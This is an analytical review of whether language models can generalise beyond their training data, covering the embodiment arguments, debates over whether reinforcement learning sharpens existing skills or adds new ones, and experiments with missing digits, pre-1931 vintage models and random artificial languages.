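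Prediction errors gave Einstein hardly any reason to develop general relativity. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to learn from. In the learning rule for Marcus's small network, for example, every change is proportional to the error δ, so the connections hardly change when δ is close to zero. If the system had responded to Mercury's drift at all, it might well have added a planet, as the astronomers did, because that was a much smaller change than curving space and time. Astronomers measured starlight bending near the Sun, which supported Einstein's theory, only after he had finished it.

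Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's principles, but he calls language models "structurally incapable" of producing those principles. He thinks a model with the principles could also plausibly find errors like the one Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913. They had almost the right equations but rejected them because they mistakenly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and the correction took two years.

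Zahavy's argument about missing errors works well against the view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery consists in compressing data, but it is weaker against language models. Einstein had a sign that something was wrong, because Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance and special relativity rules that out. Zahavy says that a model could detect contradictions between theories much as it detects bugs in code, although he thinks the repair would need something more. A model doesn't have to change its connections to propose a repair. It can write down many candidates and check whether each is consistent with what physicists already know. Whether the right one would be among them has to be tested.

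### Whether the jump needs a body

Zahavy thinks the missing ingredient is embodied simulation. He argues that Einstein could imagine how falling feels, whereas a language model manipulates the vocabulary of physics without access to what the words refer to. He proposes giving AI a world model, a simulated environment that follows consistent physical laws and in which the system can act. Google DeepMind's Genie is an early example. A video generator can show a lift falling because that is the likely continuation, but a system with a good world model could cut the lift's cable and observe what happens.

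But almost everyone knows what falling feels like, and nobody formulated the equivalence principle before Einstein, so bodily experience is clearly not enough. Critics have also questioned whether it is necessary. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that a suitable diagram or notation can replace it by making a hidden structure visible. He focuses on "identity abduction", which means discovering that two independently developed structures are the same object. In his one documented case, a model looked at a figure about the lasting traces of gravitational waves and proposed that its mathematics was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass. It then verified the match. Farmer says that a single case can refute the claim that models can never do this, but is no evidence of general ability.

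*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) offers the physicist Max Planck as another counterexample. In 1900 he assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a constant, and no bodily sensation suggested this to him. The paper presents his assumption as a response to the absurd prediction that a hot object emits infinite energy. Historians usually give more weight to new measurements, because Planck had found a formula that fit them and needed to derive it. If they are right, he had the data that Einstein lacked, but the example still counts against the claim that inventing a concept requires a body. Balani and Panda also report a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from quantum field theory. Feynman's derivation shows that thinking about falling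 isn't the only route to the equations, but not that anyone could have avoided the jump in 1915, when quantum field theory didn't exist.

Balani and Panda nevertheless believe in a structural limit of their own, that a system will abandon a basic rule only if being wrong has physical consequences for it. They add that a language model uses the same energy whether right or wrong. The second claim is plausible, but they support the first mainly with historical analogies, and a program doesn't have to use more electricity to reject a hypothesis that fails a test.

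### Incapacity or gap

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure part of the jump. It divides the jump into four steps and tests whether a model can give up its default answer when the stated conditions exclude it. In the simplest problem, the model has to describe a hidden set that lies between one input and one output. Without further conditions, the natural answer is a set with one element. The problem then limits the set to three elements and requires an operation on it that moves at least one element, undoes itself when repeated and leaves the element linked to the input in place. The only solution has three elements, and the operation swaps the two that are not linked to the input.

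On this and similar problems, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models can give an answer other than the obvious one. But the researchers supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer, while Einstein had to find both himself. Shi and colleagues say this part of the jump remains untested.

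Laboratory successes don't settle the matter either, because a hypothesis can be correct and useful without containing a new concept. *The Socratic PAUSE* notes that experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by the AI system Co-Scientist, and that Zahavy's limit is still debated.

Einstein's principle may not have contained a new concept. Balani and Panda suggest that it may be an identity abduction in Farmer's sense, because Einstein recognised two familiar quantities as the same thing. If so, the standard example of conceptual invention is close to recombination, and the hard part was seeing that a well-known coincidence needed explaining.

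Zahavy has therefore described something that nobody has clearly seen a model do, but he hasn't shown that models can't do it. If a simulator would supply what is missing, as he proposes, the limit applies to systems that work only with text, and current models can already write and run physics simulations. He also restricts the proposal to the physical sciences and allows that mathematics may need a different kind of simulation. Very few physicists have made a jump on this scale, so the lack of an example from a technology only a few years old is weak evidence that models can't make one. Without an example, though, forecasters have no track record from which to estimate when, or whether, models will begin to make such jumps.

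This argument is less closely tied to frequency than the argument about a ceiling. A concept absent from the training text is the limiting case of a rare one, with f = 0 in the earlier formula. But a model could think of the equivalence principle despite large frequency effects, or never think of it even if it decoded every shift cipher equally well. Better scores on rare ciphers or obscure programming languages would therefore do little to refute Zahavy. A more direct test would be whether a vintage model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, can arrive at a theory that came later.

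## How scaling proponents reply

Scaling proponents expect larger models, more training and more computing power to keep narrowing the gap between common and rare cases. In most of their replies, they accept that frequency effects are real and try to explain how a model with such effects could still solve a problem that nobody has solved. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on the narrower question of what reasoning training adds to a pretrained model.

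### New wholes from common parts

A problem that nobody has seen may still consist of common parts. Suppose a field has 10,000 known techniques, and a solution applies three of them in a particular order. There are then 10,000³, or a trillion, possible chains. Even if 100 million papers had each used ten chains found in no other paper, they would have covered only a billion, or 0.1% of the total. Nobody would have written down the rest, although each technique in them may appear in thousands of papers. A model that has learned the techniques and can chain them therefore has many new combinations to try.

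Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They used functions that transform strings of letters, for example by reversing them. The functions had meaningless names, so chains of them could not have appeared in the pretraining data. The model first learned each function separately. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers on chains, and it learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. It also improved at a different task for which it already had the basic skills. Training it to predict the text of the same examples had none of these effects.

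Sceptics can answer that almost all of the trillion chains are useless and that the count doesn't help anyone find the good ones. At one chain per second each, a million computers could check a trillion chains in 12 days, but checking every chain of six techniques would take them more than twice the age of the universe. Proponents, though, propose a guided search. If a model can narrow the choice at each step to ten sensible techniques, only a million six-step chains remain. So a lot depends on how well models narrow the choice on unfamiliar problems.

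Models do not automatically learn to chain skills either. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of controlled mathematics problems, reward training often brought models above 69% on individual skills, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two of those skills together. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, practice on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, and it needed at least some practice on pairs.

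Practice at combining skills carries over to new combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters solved 40% of problems made by joining three ordinary ones when trained only on ordinary problems, and 69% when also trained on joined pairs. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora saw models build arithmetic expressions with structures that were absent from training, although some structures stayed difficult. Knowing the parts is not enough, as sceptics say, but models seem able to learn how to combine them.

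### Many attempts and a checker

A frequency effect makes a rare answer improbable, but an improbable answer may be good enough if the model can try many times and a checker recognises success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts looks hopeless on an ordinary test, but with enough computing power to make 100,000 independent attempts, it has about a 99.995% chance of being right at least once. Lean is ideal for checking the attempts because it can reject wrong proofs automatically.

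*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and several universities, recommends this approach for scientific discovery and long-standing open problems. It even suggests using a large pretrained model without its later training if there is a good checker and a generous budget, because the pretrained model's attempts are more varied.

The formula is much less reassuring when p is tiny. If p is one in a trillion, 100,000 attempts have only a one-in-ten-million chance of success. Typing at random would also produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so "possible in principle" means very little here. p is smaller for long solutions because the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the "Multiplicative Barrier". A model that gets each step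 right 90% of the time completes 200 steps about once in 1.4 billion attempts.

Attempts must also be independent. Suppose an AI agent picks one approach and uses it for all 100,000 attempts. The approach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and if it is right, each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding. Any single attempt still has p = 1/10,000, but the chance of solving the problem is now about 0.1%, and attempts after the first few hundred add almost nothing to it.

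An unreliable checker is just as damaging. If each attempt has a probability p = 1/10,000 of being right, a batch of 100,000 attempts contains about 10 right answers. A checker that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 wrong attempts also lets through about 100 wrong answers, so more than 90% of the accepted results are wrong. The checker has to be more reliable when right answers are rarer. Open-ended tasks may have no usable checker, in which case more attempts only produce a longer list of suggestions.

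### How reward makes rare steps common

Reasoning training uses the same kind of search, but it also changes the model, so that the next search starts from a better place. In one common method, the software collects a group of attempts at each problem and gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. The software makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its A is about 2.6. If seven in eight succeed, each success gets only about 0.4. Rare successes therefore have the strongest effect.

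*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows how reinforcement learning can undo a frequency effect. The model had to multiply a list of +1s and −1s. A model that guesses the product directly is right half the time, while one that multiplies step by step is almost always right. When only a quarter of the training examples showed the steps, the pretrained model guessed by default, and on lists of 50 numbers it did no better than chance even after millions of examples. A few rounds of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%.

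A simplified calculation shows why it was so quick. Let w be the share of attempts that show the steps, and assume that these are always right. Among the correct attempts, the share that show the steps is

w / (w + (1 − w)/2) = 2w / (1 + w)

If the model learns to imitate its correct attempts, the share of attempts that show the steps (w) rises from 25% to 40% after one round and 57% after two. The odds of showing the steps double each round, so a model that starts by showing them in one attempt in 1,000 does so in just over half of its attempts after ten rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler type of model on this task, as long as worked examples don't become exponentially rarer as the lists get longer.

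In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, because all the rewards are 0 and every attempt equals the average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems from which the model most needs to learn. They added a few worked solutions from a teacher before continuing with rewards. This raised the share of problems that models solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points on average, but the models had not discovered the worked solutions themselves.

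Another remedy is to reward near misses. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. A pass-or-fail reward worked for a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time but failed for a smaller one that started at about 0.5%. They argue that rewarding near misses can teach even behaviour that a model almost never produces at first. Near misses are easy to define for a known quotation, but for an unsolved scientific problem, someone has to know how to recognise them.

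Pretraining frequency can also decide whether reward training works, though in one study a little exposure to the simplest cases was enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models on artificial word problems and varied how often a second kind of setting appeared in pretraining. Later reward training did not carry the models' skills over to that setting when its share was zero or 0.1%. At 1% it did, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two.

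### New ability or a sharper old one?

Even when reasoning training works, it may only make a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. If that is all the training does, pretraining still limits what the model can do, and a version of the sceptics' argument for a ceiling holds.

The main evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reasoning training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. One model with 7 billion parameters had these results on mathematics problems that it had not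 trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A trained model of the same size solved 19 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, all of them among the 23 that the original could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that reasoning training at the time did not take models beyond what they could already do. They suggested that better exploration or interaction with an environment might change this.

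With hundreds of attempts, a model might also guess the right answer. The researchers therefore read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and judged that most of those problems had at least one valid solution. Their standard was sometimes generous. In one solution they printed as correct, the model gets 1,924 for a sum of four numbers that should be 2,024, then 805 for a sum that should be 905. The errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. Guessing can't explain much of the programming results, however, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

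Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Oh and colleagues extended the comparison to agents that use tools. In a simulated online shop, a pretrained model with 31 billion parameters completed more than 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the version with later training completed 56%. The later training did increase the share of tasks that the model completed on every attempt, from 0 to 26%. The researchers ran the versions with later training with thinking mode off, so this comparison is weaker evidence about models that reason at length.

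Critics of the sharpening view say it comes from testing the wrong problems. In their online summary, Yuan and colleagues argue that the view holds only on problems where the pretrained model already does fairly well given many attempts. A blog post about their study, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that the original model caught up on single functions after enough attempts but stayed far behind on chains of three or more.

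*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more dramatic example. The researchers adapted programming problems, written in a new notation, from an old browser game about sorting robots. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, so a pass-or-fail reward taught it nothing. The researchers then gave it partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to pass or fail. It solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

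This is hard to describe as sharpening. But the training and test problems came from the same family, and the researchers had set up training so that the model could improve gradually. They also found that trained models remained weak when a task called for a qualitatively different solution. *OMEGA* reports accuracy near zero in most such settings. In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), a small model that had learned two methods of solving arithmetic puzzles discovered through reward training which method suited which puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50 to 60%, and none of them invented the other.

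A model's score over many attempts can also fall even when it has learned to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning training enabled a model to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but left it unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before. They explain the losses with the repeated-sampling formula. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1/8, then 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. Further training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, and the model may lose rare solutions to other problems.

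Their alternative focuses training on problems the model has rarely solved, and penalises wrong attempts even when every attempt in the group fails. After this training, the model solved 63.3% of the problems in a 2025 competition within 256 attempts, up from 53.3% before. That is only three more problems out of 30, but ordinary training had lowered the score.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reconciles these results by proposing that the effect of reward training depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, training makes that solution more frequent. If it can perform every step but never puts them together, reward training may have no complete solution to reinforce. A few examples of complete solutions can then make a large difference. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reward training alone stayed below 3% on chains of four string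 functions. After a warm-up that taught the model to combine functions, it reached about 50% on one version of the task and 61% on another.

The distinction between gaining a new ability and sharpening an existing one is also much less meaningful for long solutions. Suppose training only makes a model more reliable at each familiar step, from 90% to 99%. Its chance of completing 200 steps rises from one in 1.4 billion to about 13%. Nobody would have found a complete solution by sampling the original model, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something new. The sceptics' stronger argument is that every step was already familiar. These experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they are better evidence of how reasoning training works than of its limits.

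### People have frequency effects too

People also do better with things they encounter often. For example, they recognise common words faster than rare ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. This resembles GPT-4's cipher errors, in which a familiar phrase replaced the correct one. But people still invent things, so frequency effects alone don't rule out invention. The argument for a ceiling therefore needs a further premise about how models differ from people.

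Human inventors also depend on existing ideas. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and both had read Thomas Malthus on population growth. Such coincidences suggest that inventors often combine ideas available at the time. Yuan and colleagues describe combining old skills as one of the main ways people acquire new ones.

The further premise might be that frequency affects models much more than people. Someone who understands shift ciphers can decode a shift of 12 with pencil and paper about as reliably as a shift of 13, whereas GPT-4 failed at almost every uncommon shift. Models also had far more trouble than people with the altered riddles. People can often make up for unfamiliarity by taking more time. Reasoning models have moved in this direction, since o1-preview did more hidden reasoning on the rare versions of two tasks.

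A harder objection for proponents is that people built up language, mathematics and industry over thousands of years without any earlier text to learn from, so combining written ideas can't fully explain what they built. But those people had a physical world in which to test their ideas and a very long time to do it, and nobody has given a population of models anything comparable.

The comparison with people removes a bad argument for a ceiling on what models can do, but it gives no reason to expect models to invent things. A pocket calculator has never invented anything, even though it multiplies unusual numbers as reliably as common ones.

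### What the sceptical claim forbids

Some critics object that Howard's claim about what lies outside the training distribution predicts very little. If the distribution includes everything that could be assembled from all existing text, however abstract the assembly, it is hard to name anything outside it. A sceptic can then attribute any success to recombination and any failure to the task being outside the distribution, but only after seeing the result.

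In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a new point almost never lies between existing points in the strict geometric sense that Ord defined. By that definition, nearly every question that a model answers correctly would be a case of extrapolation, and the claim that models can't extrapolate would be false. Since the loose reading makes the claim empty, sceptics need a definition somewhere in between.

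The charge of untestability is fair against Howard's version of the argument, but not against those of Chollet, Marcus and Zahavy. Chollet predicted how long a new test would last, and Marcus bet on ten named tasks. Zahavy's claim that models can't invent undescribed causes is hard to test, but a model that invented one would refute it.

Scaling proponents can also make their view impossible to refute by blaming every failure on too few attempts, too little training or missing context. The missing-context explanation is at least easy to test when the missing information is known, by supplying it and seeing whether the failure goes away.

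Qu's proposal suggests a way for both sides to commit to predictions in advance. Before any reward training, researchers would measure how reliably a model performs each step of a solution in isolation and how often it produces the complete solution within a fixed number of attempts. They would then predict what the training will achieve. A sceptic could predict, for example, that a model will master every step in a specified set of problems but never produce a full solution, even after a stated amount of practice at combining steps on other problems. A single well-documented success would count against that prediction, while proponents would need to explain repeated failure.

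## What experiments show about tasks absent from training

Models perform worse on rare tasks than on common ones, and sceptics expect this decline to end in failure on tasks that never appear in training. Researchers can test this by withholding something from a model's training text, or by inventing tasks that nobody has written about.

### Slope and starting level

Suppose that a model's chance of getting a task right is

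P(correct) = s(a + b log₁₀(1 + n))

where n is the number of times the task occurred in training and s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The slope b measures how much frequency helps. With b = 0.5, each tenfold increase in a large n multiplies the odds of success by about 1.65. The constant a sets the level at n = 0, where the logarithm is zero, so it plays the same role as c in the earlier formula. It is higher if the task is easy, or if the model has learned a lot from related tasks. Two models with the same slope can then behave very differently:

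| Occurrences in training | a = −2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 73% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 98.9% |
| 0 | 12% | 95% |

Only the first model fails on tasks absent from its training. A frequency effect that persists across generations of models shows only that b is still above zero, while the sceptics' conclusion is about a.

Accuracy on rare tasks is a better guide to a, and on ciphers it has risen enormously. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, gave models seven-letter words enciphered with every shift from 1 to 25. When asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B decoded 0.8% of them, GPT-4o 79.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, 98.4%. Only three of the shifts are common online. Even if all of o3-mini's errors fell on the other 22, it got at least 98% of those right. (This is an easier test than whole sentences, and the words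 were all likely ones, so it doesn't measure answer effects.)

A frequency effect can also persist after a model has learned a correct method. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked the country they had seen more often. Later they relied on the order of the names in the question. They began to compare the actual areas only if the training text contained enough such comparisons; 0.1% of the text was enough, but 0.01% was not. Even then, they remained more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

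The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on ordinary text. The versions with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare areas, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did, so a small model's failure doesn't always predict a larger one's. However, the training text included information about all the countries, so the study doesn't test the case of n = 0.

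The formula can't settle what happens at n = 0 either, because it is built on the assumption that nothing special happens there. Going from no occurrences to one adds only 0.15 to the expression in brackets when b = 0.5. A sceptic may suspect that performance drops sharply at zero, and only experiments with n = 0 can show whether it does.

### A model that has never met the number zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) ran such an experiment with arithmetic in *Nothing from Something*. Their models learned from 10,000 problems that add and subtract two to four single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. No problem had a zero to the left of the equals sign or zero as its answer, so the models saw the symbol 0 only as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20, never as a number by itself. The main models had 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. One had first learned English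 from web text without digits or mathematical symbols, and another had no previous training.

All of them failed. They learned to do the ordinary problems, but on problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0 they showed no sign of improvement in 50,000 training steps. Learning English first made no difference. Two open models with a billion parameters did no better, although they had seen plenty of arithmetic before. (The researchers gave them new symbols for the digits, so that they couldn't simply look up what they already knew about 0.)

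The models recovered once the researchers mixed some problems containing zero into the training set. With 64 of them among the 10,000 training problems, the model that knew English got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Knowing English roughly halved the number of examples a model needed. Unlike examples given to a chatbot in a prompt, these changed the model's parameters, and the model went through each of them about 160 times.

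A steep slope and a low starting level could explain this failure without a cliff at zero. A rough fit of the formula to the two recovery figures gives a slope of about 1.5, three times as steep as in the table above. The fitted formula predicts an accuracy at n = 0 of about 9% if n counts only different examples, and about 0.4% if it also counts repetitions.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with each digit from 1 to 9 removed in turn. The model did best with missing digits in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9. In base 8, which uses the digits 0 to 7, it did worst with 0 and 7. Frequency can't explain these differences, since n was zero for the missing digit every time. The researchers suggest that the model can interpolate a missing 5 from its neighbours on both sides, whereas a digit at either end has neighbours on only one side. They found that the model's internal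 representation of a missing digit resembled those of more other digits when the missing digit was in the middle. The highest digit may also be hard because of its role in carrying. The results fit Marcus's claim that networks break down at the edge of their training data much better than they fit a claim about rarity.

There are several reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the failure with zero. In training, the symbol always came at the end of an answer, so a model could have learned that 0 means "stop here", and nothing rewarded it for treating 0 as a quantity. The models also had to answer without any working. Zeng and colleagues say they still have to test reasoning and larger scale. People found zero hard too, and by the paper's reckoning took more than 2,400 years to formally define it as a number, which the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta did in 628.

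### Python for a model from 1930

A vintage model allows a similar test on a much larger scale, because its training data should contain nothing invented after its cutoff date. The largest described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. There were no programming languages then, so they asked whether vintage models could learn to write Python from examples.

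The researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt, followed by a problem from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Vintage models of several sizes did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

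In Levine and colleagues' best example, talkie was given a function that enciphers text by shifting each letter five places. It changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that deciphers the text. They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the test allowed 100 attempts, and a model that happened to make this change in 3% of attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

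After much more training on code, a model pretrained on text from before computers can solve some real programming problems. The model card of *talkie-1930-coder* describes a version of talkie trained further on 100,000 records of software agents at work. The model solved 4.48% of the problems in a version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects. Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page gives 5.75% for talkie's "modern twin", a model of the same design that learned from the web and then had the same kind of further training. The margins of error are 0.69 and 1.04 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. Once the models had this further training, pretraining on old text was apparently no great handicap. But both scores are very low, and 100,000 records are far more help than a few examples.

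Talkie's training text also contained some later material. Such a collection can include misdated documents and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used Claude models to train talkie as a conversation partner, which they admit made its behaviour more modern.

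An outside test suggests that the leak is small. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events after 1930. It gave correct details for 0.9% of them, and never gave the right year as well. But for events before its cutoff, it gave correct details for only 53.3%, and both correct details and the right year for 34.5%. Since the model couldn't recall nearly half of what it was supposed to learn, it may also have absorbed later facts that it can't recall. Luo and colleagues also found leaks in their own model, which has a cutoff of 1913. They traced its knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running publication whose catalogue date was probably the year the series began.

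Leaked computer code would affect the Python test more than leaked history would, and a test about historical events can't detect leaked code. But any leak could only have helped talkie, so it would make the few successes less impressive but wouldn't explain the failures.

Poor data explains some of the failures, because software transcribed the old pages from scans, often badly. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie is also a weak model by current standards. Luo and colleagues ran a test of common sense on which it scored 49.8%, about the same as the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. We therefore can't infer much from its trouble with Python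 about how a leading model would handle something equally new to it.

### Languages nobody has used

Leading models are trained on text about almost everything, so researchers who want to test them on a task absent from training usually have to invent one. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) invented tasks using random artificial languages in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means learning from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters.

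Each language comes from an imaginary machine with three states. Each letter the machine reads (a, b or c) moves it to a set next state, and each state outputs 0 or 1. In one of the two tests, the model gets 30 letters, with the machine's output after each of the first 29, and has to predict the last output. For example, a machine that outputs 1 whenever it has read an even number of a's would turn "abca" into "a0b0c0a1".

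The researchers compared language models with very simple methods, such as n-gram rules. An n-gram rule takes the last few symbols, looks for the same run earlier in the sequence, and predicts the symbol that followed it. A 4-gram rule matches three symbols and predicts the fourth.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always giving the more common output | 68.9% |
| GPT-5, from examples alone | 83.6% |
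| Best language model from examples alone (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 88.7% |
| 4-gram rule | 91.1% |
| 6-gram rule | 93.5% |
| Trying every possible three-state machine | 96.4% |
| GPT-5, when told how the machine works | 96.7% |

Losing to a rule that fits in a few lines of code is a poor result for GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models can't generalise to entirely new language problems. The last row of the table complicates that conclusion, because GPT-5 did as well as an exhaustive search once the kind of machine was specified. It could do the reasoning but had not worked out from the examples what to reason about, much like Claude with the sliding puzzle.

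In the other test, models had to complete a string so that the machine would accept it. Explanations helped less here. GPT-5 got 77.9% right from examples alone. Its accuracy rose to 87.5% when the researchers described the machine as a house with red and green rooms, still below the 4-gram rule's 89.6%. With a more technical description, its accuracy was only 66.0%.

It is also uncertain whether novelty caused the poor results. Gupta and colleagues tested two language models on one fairly well-known language, in which the output depends on whether a sum is divisible by three. Despite its familiarity, both models did worse on it than they did on average. The 6-gram rule did too, so this language may just be hard. GPT-5's result also comes from only 30 languages, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

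GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may differ. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require players to discover unknown rules, and the near-perfect scores of late 2026 suggest that the leading models have become much better at this. Only testing them on Gupta and colleagues' languages could confirm the improvement for that kind of task.

### Familiar problems with new details

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made a less extreme change than inventing a whole language. They changed only the numbers in a children's puzzle. In the puzzle, Alice has three brothers and two sisters, and the solver must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister.

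GPT-4 solved one version of this puzzle almost every time and another almost never, though only the numbers differed. The researchers used control questions about the same family to rule out some simple explanations. Models that failed the puzzle could reliably say how many girls there were in total, which is also the answer to the puzzle.

Reasoning models did better on average, but the accuracy of many still varied between versions of the same puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it averaged 58.8% on a similar puzzle about friends, and its accuracy differed widely between versions. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly and averaged above 70% on this puzzle and two harder ones. The researchers couldn't rule out that these two models had seen similar problems in training. The concern was reasonable because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released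 the month after they published the original puzzle, solved it almost perfectly but did badly on a close relative that they had not yet published. A small Llama model that they deliberately trained on the original showed the same pattern.

GPT-4's success rate ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 100% across these versions, although they seem equally hard to a person and probably none was common before the researchers published them. No one counted how often any of them occurred in training, so the study doesn't measure a frequency effect. It does suggest that a in the formula can vary a lot between problems that look the same to us. Sceptics can fairly say that a model's good average on new problems isn't enough to predict whether it will solve the next one. Nezhurina and colleagues concede that they tried only a few variations, and the models they tested are now old.

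Grammar allows a cleaner test, since researchers can keep a rule fixed and replace the words with rarer ones. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) adapts a test in which a model should assign a higher probability to a sentence like "Victoria finds this book" than to "Victoria finds these book". It covers 67 kinds of contrast, each with common, rare and very rare words. White and Arase estimate that a typical common word in the test occurs about 1,100 times per 100 million words of text, and a typical very rare one about seven times.

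Average accuracy for each of the seven models was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. White and Arase also checked word pairs from the sentences, such as a verb and its object, against a large collection of American English. They found no example of 86% of the pairs from the very rare sentences, compared with 18% from the common sentences. So the models seem to apply grammatical rules to word combinations they have rarely or never seen.

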